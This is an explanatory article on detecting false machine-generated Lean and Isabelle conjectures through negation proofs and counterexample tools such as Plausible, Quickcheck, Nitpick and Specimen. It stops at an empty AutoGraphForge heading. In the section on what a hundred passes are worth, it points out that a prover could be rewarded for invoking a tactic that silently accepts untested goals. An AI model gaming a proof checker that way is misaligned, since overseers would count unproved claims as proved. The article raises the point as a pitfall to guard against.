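# Detecting false machine-generated conjectures by negation proofs and counterexample search

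## False conjectures in formal self-training

Automated theorem proving is the search for mathematical proofs by computer. Many recent provers are language models that write proofs in the formal language of a proof assistant, software that checks every step. These models improve with practice, but they need far more formal statements to practise on than people have written. Developers therefore use models to write statements too, by inventing conjectures, varying hard problems or translating problems from ordinary mathematical prose. A *generated conjecture* is a formal statement that a model has written in any of these ways.

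Many generated conjectures are false, and a failed proof attempt does not show which ones, because a prover also fails on true statements that are too hard for it. To show that a statement is false, the prover can try to prove its negation, or a program can search for a *counterexample*, a value that satisfies every hypothesis but makes the conclusion false.

### What Lean checks

Most of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to its official manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, the project aims to combine convenient automation with the trust that a small logical kernel provides. The kernel checks each proof as a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. People and models usually write tactics instead of proof terms. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement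 learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's Lean prover AlphaProof, explains that tactics are small programs that transform the current hypotheses and goals one step at a time and build the proof term in the background. Definitions such as "prime number" come from Mathlib, a large library that the Lean community maintains.

A formal statement has variables, each with a type, then hypotheses about them, then a conclusion after a colon:

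```lean
theorem some_name (x : X) (h : H x) : C x := by
  sorry
```

This means "for every x of type X, if H x holds, then C x holds", or ∀ x, H x → C x. `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. For example, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 research-related statements in Lean, contains a conjecture by Robin Hartshorne about vector bundles on projective space. The conjecture's variables are a natural number n and a bundle F, its hypotheses are `7 ≤ n` and `F.rank = 2`, and its conclusion is that F splits.

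When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions the file imports. A user can list the axioms behind any theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three as standard, and a leftover `sorry` appears in the list as an extra axiom. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that if a translator misstates a problem in Lean, the kernel will rigorously check proofs of the wrong statement.

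### The training loop

A *conjecture generator*, which may be a model or an ordinary program, writes statements. A *prover* tries to prove each one within a time or computation limit, and Lean accepts or rejects the result. For AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues turned about one million natural-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem.

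The simplest way to learn from the results is *expert iteration*. A model attempts many problems, the checker discards every attempt that fails, and the developers fine-tune the model on the proofs that remain. The improved model then attempts the problems again. Reinforcement learning turns the same verdicts into a reward, a number the model is trained to increase. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else.

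The *pass rate* of a statement is the share of a prover's attempts on it that yield a checked proof. If 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the pass rate is 0.25. A statement with a pass rate of zero uses up its whole budget of attempts and adds nothing to the training set. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when hard problems produce no proofs, expert iteration can keep returning to easy ones. A false statement also has a pass rate of zero, and further training cannot raise it. False statements can therefore be confused with extremely difficult ones, which is a bigger problem if the generator is rewarded for statements that the prover finds difficult.

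### An example: n² + n + 41

Consider the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. The polynomial is a famous one, usually associated with Leonhard Euler, and its early values are 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. All the values from n = 0 to n = 39 are prime, the last of them being 1601. At n = 40 the run ends: 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 · 41 + 41 = 41², which is 1681. In Lean the claim is

```lean
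theorem euler_prime (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  sorry
```

No tactic proof can replace this `sorry`. A prover might still spend a long time looking for one, because the small cases all support the statement.

The *closed negation* of a statement is the negation of the whole of it, with all variables and hypotheses inside: ¬(∀ x, H x → C x). A *disproof* is a proof of the closed negation that Lean has checked, and a statement with a disproof counts as *refuted*. For the example a disproof takes three lines:

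```lean
theorem euler_prime_refuted :
    ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

The first tactic assumes the universal claim and names it `h`. The second applies `h` to 40, which gives the statement that 40² + 40 + 41 is prime. The third, `norm_num`, calculates with explicit numbers and reduces this statement to a contradiction, which finishes the proof.

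All the mathematical content here lies in the choice of 40, and an equivalent form of the negation makes that plain. To deny that every n has a property is to assert that some n lacks it:

```lean
theorem euler_counterexample :
    ∃ n : ℕ, ¬ Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) :=
  ⟨40, by norm_num⟩
```

When a conjecture has hypotheses, its closed negation ¬(∀ x, H x → C x) first becomes ∃ x, ¬(H x → C x). An implication fails only when its premise holds and its conclusion does not, so this becomes ∃ x, H x ∧ ¬C x, the form on which Li and colleagues build their training tasks. A counterexample must therefore satisfy the hypotheses and violate the conclusion. If the statement about n² + n + 41 had the hypothesis n < 40, the number 40 would no longer be a counterexample, and forty separate calculations would prove the statement. Negating only the conclusion gives "n² + n + 41 is never prime", a different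 claim, which is false at n = 0.

A counterexample, together with a proof that it is one, disproves a conjecture, but a proof of the closed negation need not identify a counterexample. One example is the disproof of the claim that an irrational number raised to an irrational power is always irrational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, then the base √2 and exponent √2 refute the claim. If it is irrational, then raising it to the power √2 gives 2, so the base √2^√2 and exponent √2 refute the claim. This argument disproves the claim without settling which pair is the counterexample. Lean permits such reasoning because one of its three standard axioms supplies classical logic. Proving the negation is therefore the more general method, while counterexample search is narrower and often easier.

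### False, unprovable, independent, undecided

A statement of the form ∀ x, H x → C x is *false* when a counterexample exists, whether or not anyone has found it. It is *unprovable* when no proof from Lean's axioms exists, and *independent* of the axioms when neither it nor its closed negation has a proof. It is *undecided* when a prover has neither proved nor refuted it within the budget spent so far. Only undecided status depends on the search, so a better prover or a larger budget can change it.

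If Lean is consistent, a statement that has a disproof cannot also have a proof. Lean defines ¬S as S → False, so a proof of ¬S is a function that turns any proof of S into a proof of the absurd proposition False, from which every statement follows. If S and ¬S both had proofs, applying this function to the proof of S would prove False, which is impossible in a consistent system. The claim about n² + n + 41 has a disproof, so it has no proof. The same is true of any false claim ∀ n, P n in which each case P n can be settled by calculation, because the calculation at a counterexample gives a disproof. False statements with a more complicated logical form may have no such disproof, and ruling out proofs of them requires the stronger assumption that Lean's axioms prove no falsehoods.

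The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes Lean's three standard axioms as known to be consistent, but Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* gives a more qualified history. His earlier work showed that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if standard set theory is consistent together with assumptions about certain very large infinite sets (n inaccessible cardinals for each n). Lean 4 extended the kernel, so that proof no longer applies directly, and the extensions introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro's project to rebuild and verify the checker exposed one, which has since been fixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug outside the kernel, in versions before 4.20.0, that let a tactic named `apply?` report success for theorems the kernel had never checked. At least three published "proofs" from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. These bugs give little reason to doubt an ordinary disproof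 like the one above, but if a system ever found both a proof and a disproof of the same statement, it would have found a fault in its checker.

In a consistent system, every statement is provable, disprovable, or independent. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, has independent statements. The best-known example in set theory is the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. *OEIS Open* (2026), an experiment on conjectures about integer sequences, mentions independence as a caveat, since a prover can neither prove nor disprove an independent conjecture. If a claim's individual cases can each be checked and the claim is independent, it must be true, because a counterexample would have refuted it.

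An undecided statement may belong to any of these groups. Failure to prove a statement is weak evidence that it is false. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For a true statement with p = 0.01, 64 attempts all fail about 53% of the time. With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts all fail about 37% of the time. A statement may also be true and provable even though p is practically zero for the current model.

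Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows both sources of failure. They gave two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, 20 benchmark problems whose Lean versions were unprovable because of errors. Neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. At least 15 of the 20 therefore remained unsolved by both models, and no one could have told from the scores alone that those problems had changed.

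A failed proof attempt is informative in some narrow settings. Lean's tactic `decide` evaluates propositions that a terminating procedure can settle. When it fails on 1 ≠ 1, Lean reports that the proposition is false. In general, no such procedure exists for claims about all natural numbers. Testing particular values, in order or at random, can find a counterexample, but for the polynomial above, testing the first forty values would have found none.

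### How generated conjectures come to be false

Some generated conjectures are bad guesses. Others come from true statements that lost something, often a hypothesis, when they were translated into Lean. For example, the statement "if n is even and n < 40, then n² + n + 41 is prime" is true. It becomes false without n < 40, because 40 is even and 40² + 40 + 41 = 41², but it remains true without "n is even". Li and colleagues produce candidate false statements in bulk by deleting hypotheses from proved theorems, and they warn that a hypothesis used in one proof may not be necessary to the theorem. Deletion also happens by accident. A 1991 olympiad problem asks for a proof that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 distinct midpoints between them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that an early Lean version in the benchmark CombiBench did not require the points to be different, which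 made the statement false, because 997 copies of the same point have only one midpoint.

An untested boundary value can also make a statement false. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, whereas "for every n" in a textbook often means every positive n. The statement n < 2n holds for all positive integers but fails at 0. Boundary errors can also make a theorem vacuously true, because nothing satisfies its hypothesis. In a problem from the benchmark FormalMATH, the hypothesis says that for every n the terms a_d, summed over the divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version lets n be 0, for which Mathlib gives an empty set of divisors. The hypothesis then becomes 0 = 1 at n = 0, so no sequence satisfies it.

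Mistranslation covers changes to the logic or the content. "For every n there is a prime larger than n" is Euclid's theorem. Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is a prime larger than every n", which is absurd. A less obvious case comes from ProverBench, another benchmark in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues. The source gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, but it has swapped x and u. The Lean version also omits the definition of u, so u can be any integer. With x = 1, y = 0, u = 5 and n = 0, the equation holds but the formula becomes 1 + 5√3 = 1, which is false.

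The remaining errors come from Lean's conventions. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives 8 − 20 = 0 and 5 / 0 = 0 as examples. The first convention makes "a − b + b = a" false for natural numbers when a = 0 and b = 1, because the left side is 1. The second makes "a / b · b = a" false when a = 1 and b = 0, even for real numbers. *FormalRx* (2026) includes truncated subtraction and division in its classification of errors in machine translation into Lean, and its example of a missing premise is b ≠ 0.

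It is hard to say how often each cause occurs in raw machine output. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 faulty statements that its maintainers corrected. In 140, the Lean text misrepresented the source, for instance with a wrong quantifier or an omitted hypothesis. Another 103 errors came from overlooking how Lean treats types and operators, including zero and subtraction, and 23 came from missing a convention that the source left unstated. These figures describe a collection that experts review, and a mistranslated statement is often not false. A later audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 that departed from their sources, but only four of those were unprovable as written.

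One FormalMATH exercise is true as written but false in its Lean version, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 when the result would be negative. The exercise defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M starts at 2, so M lies inside N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, and N becomes 5, 10, 17 and so on. Now 2 is in M but not in N, so the statement is false, and N lies inside M instead. A disproof of the Lean version is valid but does not show that the original exercise is false. The Lean version can still be useful in training because, as Hubert and colleagues observe, an unfaithful translation remains a well-formed problem that a prover can try to prove or disprove.

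## Plausible, Quickcheck and Nitpick: testing a conjecture before proving it

Many false conjectures fail at small values such as 0, 1 or 2. A program can catch these by evaluating the conjecture at a few dozen inputs, which usually takes far less computation than a serious proof attempt. Programmers call this property-based testing. Its best-known tool is QuickCheck, a Haskell library, and most major proof assistants now have a counterpart.

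Lean's counterpart is the Plausible library. Its main tactic, `plausible`, looks for values that contradict the current goal and prints the first counterexample it finds. People use it to check a lemma before proving it, and a conjecture generator can run the same tests to filter its output.

### How Plausible runs a test

One example in Plausible's documentation is a claim about lists of natural numbers:

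```lean
example (ns : List Nat) (h : ∃ m ∈ ns, m < 3) :
    ∀ k ∈ ns, k < 5 := by
  plausible
```

This means that if a list contains a number below 3, then all its numbers are below 5. The list [0, 5] is a counterexample.

The tactic first moves the variable and the hypothesis back into the goal, giving the closed statement ∀ ns, (∃ m ∈ ns, m < 3) → (∀ k ∈ ns, k < 5). Lean then builds a test for this statement from the outside in. The variable `ns` needs a *sampler*, a program that produces random lists of natural numbers. The "there exists" in the hypothesis becomes one more variable, because "if some m in the list is below 3, then…" means the same as "for every m in the list, if m is below 3, then…". The remaining comparisons, m < 3 and k < 5, must each be *decidable*, meaning that Lean has a procedure that returns true or false for it. If Lean cannot find a sampler or procedure that it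 needs, the tactic normally stops with an error.

Each sampler has a size setting that limits its output. In Plausible's *Arbitrary Typeclass*, the module with the basic samplers, the sampler for natural numbers picks a random number between 0 and the current size. The size also controls the length of random lists in Plausible. By default, a run consists of 100 tests, and the size rises during the run towards a maximum of 100.

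For each sample, Plausible evaluates the hypothesis first. If the hypothesis is false, Plausible discards the sample without counting it as a pass or a failure, and draws another. An implication with a false premise is true, so without this rule a run on lists of large numbers would pass every time without testing the conclusion. By default, Plausible tries ten times to find a suitable sample for a test before giving up on that test.

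If the hypothesis holds and the conclusion is false, the sample is a counterexample. Plausible then tries to shrink it, because people understand small counterexamples more easily. For a natural number, it generates candidates by repeated halving, so 5 gives 2, 1 and 0. It picks the first candidate that still falsifies the statement and repeats the process from there, stopping when no candidate falsifies it. Each candidate is smaller than the number it came from, so the process always ends.

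Shrinking does not always end at the smallest counterexample. For the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, the smallest is 40. If a run finds 81, halving gives 40, and the program reports 40. If it finds 82, halving gives 41, which is also a counterexample because 41² + 41 + 41 = 41 · 43. The remaining candidates 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 all give primes, so the program reports 41. If it finds 84, the program reports 84 because none of the candidates is a counterexample.

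A Plausible run returns `success`, `gaveUp` or `failure`. According to the documentation of Plausible's *Testable Class*, a `failure` contains the counterexample's values, the number of shrinking steps and a proof that the statement is false, which rules out false alarms about the Lean statement. For the claim that two arrays of equal size are equal, Plausible prints a short message with the arrays `#[0]` and `#[1]`, the true hypothesis 1 = 1 and the false conclusion `#[0] = #[1]`.

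The tactic then ends with an error, so the file does not yet contain a disproof. A person or a prover has to write one from the counterexample, as in the three-line disproof for n² + n + 41.

### What a hundred passes are worth

If all 100 tests pass, `plausible` behaves like `admit`, a tactic that accepts a goal without a proof, so the result can look like success. *slim_check, giving up, deterministic timeout* (Huỳnh, 2021) describes how Lean displayed "goals accomplished" when the predecessor of `plausible` found no counterexample. A training system that checked only for error messages would reward a model for calling the tactic on any conjecture that passes the tests. The theorem's list of axioms shows the problem, because `admit` leaves the same extra axiom as `sorry`.

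The strength of the evidence from passed tests depends on how common counterexamples are. If each independent sample has probability p of being a counterexample, N samples all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, as with repeated proof attempts. For n² + n + 41, 14 of the 100 values below 100 are counterexamples (40, 41, 44, 49, 56, 65, 76, 81, 82, 84, 87, 89, 91 and 96). So p = 0.14, and 100 uniform draws from these values all miss with probability 0.86¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

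Rarer counterexamples are much harder to find:

| Share of samples that are counterexamples | Chance that 100 draws miss them all | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.00003% | 20 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives N ≈ 3/p for small p. Conversely, if 100 draws all pass, p is probably below about 3%, since a larger p would have produced a counterexample at least 95% of the time.

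Plausible changes the size during a run, so its samples are not uniform over a fixed range. If the sizes go from 0 to 99, increasing by one with each test, the first 40 tests cannot reach 40, the smallest counterexample to the claim about n² + n + 41, and later tests still draw many small numbers. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all 100 tests gives about a 0.3% chance of finding no counterexample, which is small but about 10,000 times the figure for uniform draws.

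The effect is easiest to see for a conjecture with a single counterexample v below 100. Once the size s reaches v, a test draws v with probability 1/(s + 1) and misses it with probability s/(s + 1). The chance that the whole run misses is therefore

v/(v + 1) · (v + 1)/(v + 2) · … · 99/100 = v/100.

If only 0 refutes the conjecture, the run always finds it, because the first test can only draw 0. If only 40 refutes it, the run misses it 40% of the time, and if only 99 does, 99% of the time. With 100 uniform draws, the chance of a miss would be 37% in each case. Rising sizes therefore suit errors that are common in translations into Lean, such as the statement n < 2n, which fails only at 0, but they are worse at finding isolated counterexamples at larger numbers.

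All of this depends on the sampler's range. Plausible's documentation gives 258 as a counterexample to the false claim that every even number is below 100. With the current sampler and the default maximum size, 258 cannot come up. If the sizes stop at 99, no counterexample can come up, and the claim passes every time until the user raises the maximum. Sometimes no practical range is large enough. For example, 991n² + 1 is a perfect square for some positive n, but the smallest such n is about 1.2 × 10²⁸. Random sampling would not find it, but number theorists can find it by solving the equation m² − 991n² = 1, for which they have an efficient method.

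### Checking every case with `decide`

When a conjecture covers only finitely many cases, Lean can check all of them, and then no chance of a miss remains. The tactic `decide` does this for many finite types:

```lean
example : ∀ x : Fin 6, x * x * x = x := by decide

example : ¬ ∀ x : Fin 7, x * x * x = x := by decide
```

`Fin 6` is the type of the numbers from 0 to 5, with arithmetic modulo 6. Each of the six numbers equals its own cube, so the first line is a complete proof. The claim is false modulo 7 because 2³ = 8, which leaves remainder 1. The second line is a complete disproof, but it doesn't give the counterexample 2, and neither does the error message from trying to prove the false claim with `decide`.

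The method also works for some claims about infinitely many cases. A proof that the claim fails for some n below 100 shows that it does not hold for all n. Unlike random testing, a successful check up to 100 proves that the claim holds for every n below 100.

The main obstacle is the number of cases. Three variables that each take 100 values produce a million combinations. A graph on seven labelled vertices has 21 possible edges, so there are 2²¹ such graphs, or about two million. On ten vertices there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Lean's kernel also evaluates slowly because it checks each step. A variant of `decide`, `native_decide`, runs compiled code and is much faster, but its proofs depend on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler.

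### Quickcheck and Nitpick

The proof assistant Isabelle has two main counterexample tools, which work in very different ways. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) explains that users need them because both beginners and experts state false theorems and then lose hours trying to prove them.

Quickcheck, named after the Haskell tool, runs automatically whenever a user states a lemma. Suppose a user claims that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the original order. Quickcheck returns the counterexample [a₁] and [a₂]. Reversing the joined list gives [a₂, a₁], but joining the reversed lists gives [a₁, a₂].

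The original version of Quickcheck translated the statement into a program and ran it on random values. Paulson and colleagues recount that it could take forever on conditional statements, because most random values made the premise false. Lukas Bulwahn later refined it in three ways, including exhaustive testing and samplers constructed from the premises. Exhaustive testing tries all small values in order, so it cannot skip a small counterexample, but it reaches large ones late or never. The samplers generate only values that satisfy the premises.

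The remaining refinement was *narrowing*, which runs the test on partly unknown values. Suppose the premise requires a sorted list. A random list of ten different numbers is in increasing order with probability 1/10!, or one in 3,628,800. Narrowing starts with an unknown list and fills in an element only when the evaluation needs it. If the first two elements are 5 and 3, the list is not sorted whatever comes next, so the search discards in one step all lists that begin this way.

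Nitpick looks for a *countermodel*, a finite mathematical structure in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. It searches with a SAT solver rather than by running the statement as a program. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true.

The conjecture that every group is commutative, meaning that a · b always equals b · a, is false, and its smallest counterexamples have six elements. To find one, a tool in Nitpick's style can introduce a variable for each statement of the form "a · b = c", which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 variables. It then gives a solver the group axioms and the requirement that some a · b differs from b · a as conditions on these variables. Each choice the solver makes rules out many others, so it considers only a tiny part of the possible multiplication tables. Only 120 of the 6³⁶ (about 10²⁸)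 possible tables are noncommutative groups, so random sampling would practically never produce one.

Paulson and colleagues consider Nitpick better suited to set theory and logic, and especially good at finite combinatorial problems. Quickcheck is most effective for programs and for relations defined by a list of rules. The claim about n² + n + 41 suits Quickcheck, which can do the arithmetic directly. It is awkward for Nitpick, because a finite model has to represent numbers as large as 41².

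Both tools miss some false claims that a mathematician would refute quickly. One is that a function from a set to itself must take every value in the set if it never repeats a value. This is true for all finite sets, so a search through finite sets of any size finds no counterexample. On the natural numbers, the function n + 1 is a counterexample, because it never repeats a value and never takes the value 0. Testing fails too, because no finite number of evaluations can show that a function on an infinite set never repeats a value.

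A search that stops at a fixed size can also miss a counterexample that is only slightly larger. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) gives an example with two database queries, one that keeps only groups of at least three rows and one that returns nothing. A checker limited to tables of two rows reports that the queries are equivalent, which is correct for tables of that size. With a limit of three rows, it finds the difference.

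### Statements that are hard to test

A test needs a conclusion that a finite calculation can show to be false. "For every n there is a prime larger than n" has no such conclusion. For a given n, a program can search for a larger prime and find one, but if it has not found one yet, it cannot conclude that none exists. The same is true of any claim that a suitable object exists somewhere in an infinite range, unless the statement also bounds the search.

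With the setting `sorryIfNoTestable`, Plausible silently accepts a goal when Lean cannot assemble a test, instead of raising an error. This may be convenient for a person who wants to continue working, but in an automated filter an untestable conjecture would look the same as one that had passed 100 tests.

Real numbers are another obstacle because Mathlib defines each one through infinite sequences of rational numbers that approximate it, and no general procedure can decide whether two such sequences approach the same number. A common substitute is to test with rational numbers, whose arithmetic and comparison are exact. A rational counterexample usually refutes the original claim too, but some claims fail only at irrational values. For example, "x² is never 2" holds for all rational x but fails for x = √2.

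A function on the natural numbers has infinitely many values, so a program can't print it in full or shrink it directly. Plausible instead samples a finite description, or *proxy*, which it can print and shrink, and interprets the proxy as a function for the test. This is enough to test a claim about f(0) and f(1), but not to check a hypothesis such as "f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y", which is typical of olympiad problems. Checking that hypothesis would take infinitely many evaluations.

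Abstract structures raise a similar difficulty. When a statement begins "for every type α", Plausible tests it with α as the integers. The lists [−4] and [1] are then enough to refute the claim that joining two lists in either order gives the same result. But a claim that is true for the integers and fails only for some finite type will pass. To test a statement about every group, a sampler would have to produce operations that satisfy the group axioms, and random operations almost never do, as the count of multiplication tables shows.

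Even if Lean can evaluate every part of a statement, few samples may satisfy the hypotheses. If one sample in a hundred does, ten attempts to find one all fail about 90% of the time, so most tests end without a result. In *Integrating Testing and Interactive Theorem Proving*, Chamarthi, Dillinger and colleagues (2011) give a more extreme example, the false conjecture that no isosceles triangle with whole-number sides has a third side that is both the product of the other two and greater than 256. They report that straightforward random testing fails badly on it.

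To see why, let the sides be a, b and c, with c = ab. Each side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together, so ab < a + b, which is equivalent to (a − 1)(b − 1) < 1. This means that a or b must be 1, so the counterexamples are the triangles with sides (1, c, c) or (c, 1, c), where c > 256. If each side is a random integer from 1 to k, only 2(k − 256) of the k³ possible triples are counterexamples. Even with the best choice, k = 384, only about one triple in 221,000 is a counterexample.

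After the algebra, only c is left to choose, and any value above 256 gives a counterexample. Chamarthi and colleagues automate this idea in the ACL2 Sedan, a version of the theorem prover ACL2 that they use to teach first-year students. The prover simplifies the conjecture, and the system tests the simpler goals and converts any counterexample back into one for the original conjecture. The conversion needs care because a proof step can replace a goal with a stronger one. A true conjecture may then lead to a false subgoal, whose counterexample does not refute the conjecture.

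In the ACL2 Sedan, testing also guides the proof search. ACL2 sometimes tries to prove a more general statement than the one it needs. This generalization is itself a machine-generated conjecture. If a quick test refutes it, the system makes the prover go back and choose another step, which avoids a long attempt to prove something false.

### Samplers that satisfy the hypotheses

When random values rarely meet a condition, the usual remedy is a sampler that produces only values that do. Plausible lets users write one by hand. Its documentation defines a type of pairs of natural numbers x and y with x ≤ y. Drawing both numbers independently would often break the condition, so the sampler draws x and a difference d and returns x and x + d, which always satisfy it. *Instances for Plausible* uses the same approach in Apportionmentlib, a Lean library about elections. Its samplers let `plausible`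 test claims such as "the first party has at most 15 more votes than the second".

Specimen, a library that extends Plausible, automatically generates such samplers for *inductive relations*, which are defined by a list of rules. For example, the even numbers are defined by the rules "0 is even" and "if n is even, so is n + 2". A program can apply these rules forwards to produce 0, 2, 4 and so on, so it never has to discard an odd number. The same method produces balanced trees, search trees and programs that follow the typing rules of a small language, all of which are very rare among random values.

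Specimen's `specimen_test` command takes a whole conjecture, generates values that satisfy the hypotheses, and checks the conclusion for each of them. The order in which it handles the hypotheses can matter a lot. For a conjecture about a sorted list and a number in that list, it is best to generate the list first and then pick one of its elements. Guessing the number first wastes samples, because it may not be in the list. Specimen compares possible orders and favors those that avoid such guesses.

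By default the command runs 100 tests, one at each size from 1 to 100. It reports discarded attempts separately from passes, so a user can see whether the conjecture passed real tests or the program found no suitable values. Unlike `plausible`, the `specimen` tactic leaves the goal open if it finds no counterexample, so a pass cannot be mistaken for a proof. The approach depends on hypotheses that have the form of rules. Mathlib does not define prime numbers this way, for example, so the program has no rules to run forwards for a hypothesis that n is prime.

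Gadgil and colleagues adapt Plausible for SeQLean, a system that checks translations from ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for database queries. A language model translates the same request twice, and SeQLean tries to prove in Lean the conjecture that both queries give the same result on every possible database. If the results differ on any database, at least one translation is wrong.

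Before it attempts a proof, SeQLean looks for a database on which the two queries differ, so that a false conjecture does not use up the whole proof budget. It generates many small databases and evaluates both queries on each one. In one example, the first query returns employees who have a matching department, and the second returns all employees. The search finds a database with one employee and no departments, on which the first query returns nothing and the second returns one row.

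Random text would rarely expose a difference between queries that mention specific values, because practically no random password would match a query for the password "pw123". When Gadgil and colleagues apply the system to malicious database queries, they therefore fill most cells of the random tables with values from the two queries. If the search finds a difference, `decide` checks it, which gives a disproof verified by Lean.

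Gadgil and colleagues tested SeQLean on two established collections of query pairs. In the collection drawn from research literature, 29 of the 64 pairs are not equivalent. Random search refuted eight of these, and Lean refuted seven more by checking databases that a language model proposed. VeriEQL, a checker that uses a constraint solver on tables of limited size, refuted all 29. Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge that solving for a counterexample has a built-in advantage over sampling.

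The other collection, Calcite, contains 397 pairs, of which only four are not equivalent. The search found differences for 15 pairs, none of them among these four. Lean had correctly verified that the formal queries gave different results, but Gadgil and colleagues discarded all 15 because the formal versions did not match the original problems. They attribute the errors mainly to missing constraints. Many of the original pairs are equivalent only if, for example, every order belongs to an existing customer, and the sampler ignored such rules. VeriEQL made the same kind of error when its developers switched the constraints off, reporting 23 differences, of which one was genuine. With the constraints on, it reported exactly the four genuine differences.

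## AbductionProver and AutoGraphForge: testing applied to generated conjectures

A person who uses Quickcheck or Plausible usually tests one lemma at a time. A program that writes its own conjectures may produce hundreds in a run, so it has to filter them automatically. AbductionProver discards a false conjecture, while AutoGraphForge adds the counterexample to the data it uses to generate new conjectures. Generative Logic proves the negations of false arithmetic statements and uses them to test later conjectures.

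### AbductionProver: lemmas that help and are not false

*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (Nagashima and Goc, 2026) describes a tool that invents lemmas when Isabelle cannot prove a goal directly. The main example concerns two programs that reverse a list. `rev2` reverses everything after the first element and then puts the first element at the end. `rev1` takes two lists and moves elements one at a time from the front of the first list to the front of the second. The goal is `rev1 xs [] = rev2 xs`, meaning that both programs give the same result if `rev1`'s second list starts empty.

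A direct induction on `xs` fails because the second list is no longer empty after one step of `rev1`, but the induction hypothesis covers only the empty list. The proof succeeds with the more general lemma `rev1 xs ys = rev2 xs + ys`, where `+` joins two lists. Setting `ys` to the empty list then gives the goal.

Nagashima and Goc want a lemma that helps to prove the goal, is itself provable, and is easier to prove than the goal. To check that a lemma helps, AbductionProver assumes it and tries to prove the goal. Whether the lemma is provable can't be determined in advance, so AbductionProver checks that Quickcheck and Nitpick find no counterexample. Only proving the lemma shows that it was easy enough.

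A lemma has to pass both checks. The trivial statement True has no counterexample but does not help prove the goal, while the statement False helps prove every goal because anything follows from it. False candidates can look much more reasonable than this. *Goal-Oriented Conjecturing for Isabelle/HOL* (Nagashima and Parsert, 2018) describes an earlier tool for the same problem, which generates the conjecture `rev1 xs ys = ys + rev2 xs`. Like the correct lemma, this conjecture gives the goal when `ys` is empty, so the proof check accepts it. Testing it with `xs = [1]` and `ys = [2]` shows that it is false, because the left side is [1, 2] and the right side is [2, 1].

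AbductionProver gets its candidates from 16 templates for common laws, such as commutativity and associativity, and from six ways of mutating a goal:

- dropping an assumption
- deleting a function
- replacing a repeated term with a variable
- turning an implication into an equation
- renaming some occurrences of a variable
- replacing a constant with a variable and then inserting a related function.

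The last mutation turns the goal about `rev1` into the correct lemma. Deleting `rev2` from that lemma gives `rev1 xs ys = xs + ys`, which fails for `xs = [1, 2]` and an empty `ys`. Nagashima and Parsert's tool produced more than 130 mutants from the original goal.

The filter runs Quickcheck first and calls Nitpick, which is often slower, only if Quickcheck finds no counterexample. It keeps the results in a lookup table because different branches of the search often produce the same conjecture. The counterexamples do not affect the choice of later mutations.

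AbductionProver then assumes all the remaining conjectures at once and runs Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls external automatic provers. If Sledgehammer proves the goal, AbductionProver records which conjectures the proof used, removes one of them and tries again, which can reveal other useful combinations. Pooling the conjectures saves time, but it makes an undetected false one more harmful, since Sledgehammer may derive the goal from it instead of from the good lemmas. This wastes effort but cannot produce a false theorem, because AbductionProver must still prove every lemma it has assumed. Nagashima and Goc acknowledge that many of the conjectures that emerge from this step are false or redundant.

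They do not report how many candidates the counterexample tools remove. The closest figures are in *Template-Based Conjecturing for Automated Induction in Isabelle/HOL* (Nagashima, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a tool that used only the templates. It ran Quickcheck for up to one second per conjecture and Nitpick for up to two. A call to Sledgehammer could take 10 seconds in the first round of proof attempts and 30 in the second, so a test could save much more time than it took. On 135 benchmark problems of easy and intermediate difficulty, the tool proved or refuted all but a few of its conjectures. Mutated goals are probably harder to settle than the standard laws that the templates express.

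Data61's *Releases* records that the October 2023 version of AbductionProver brought Nitpick back and automatically proved ten problems from the same benchmark. That version also changed the search order and other filters, so the result does not show how much Nitpick contributed.

### AutoGraphForge: a conjecture from table to proof

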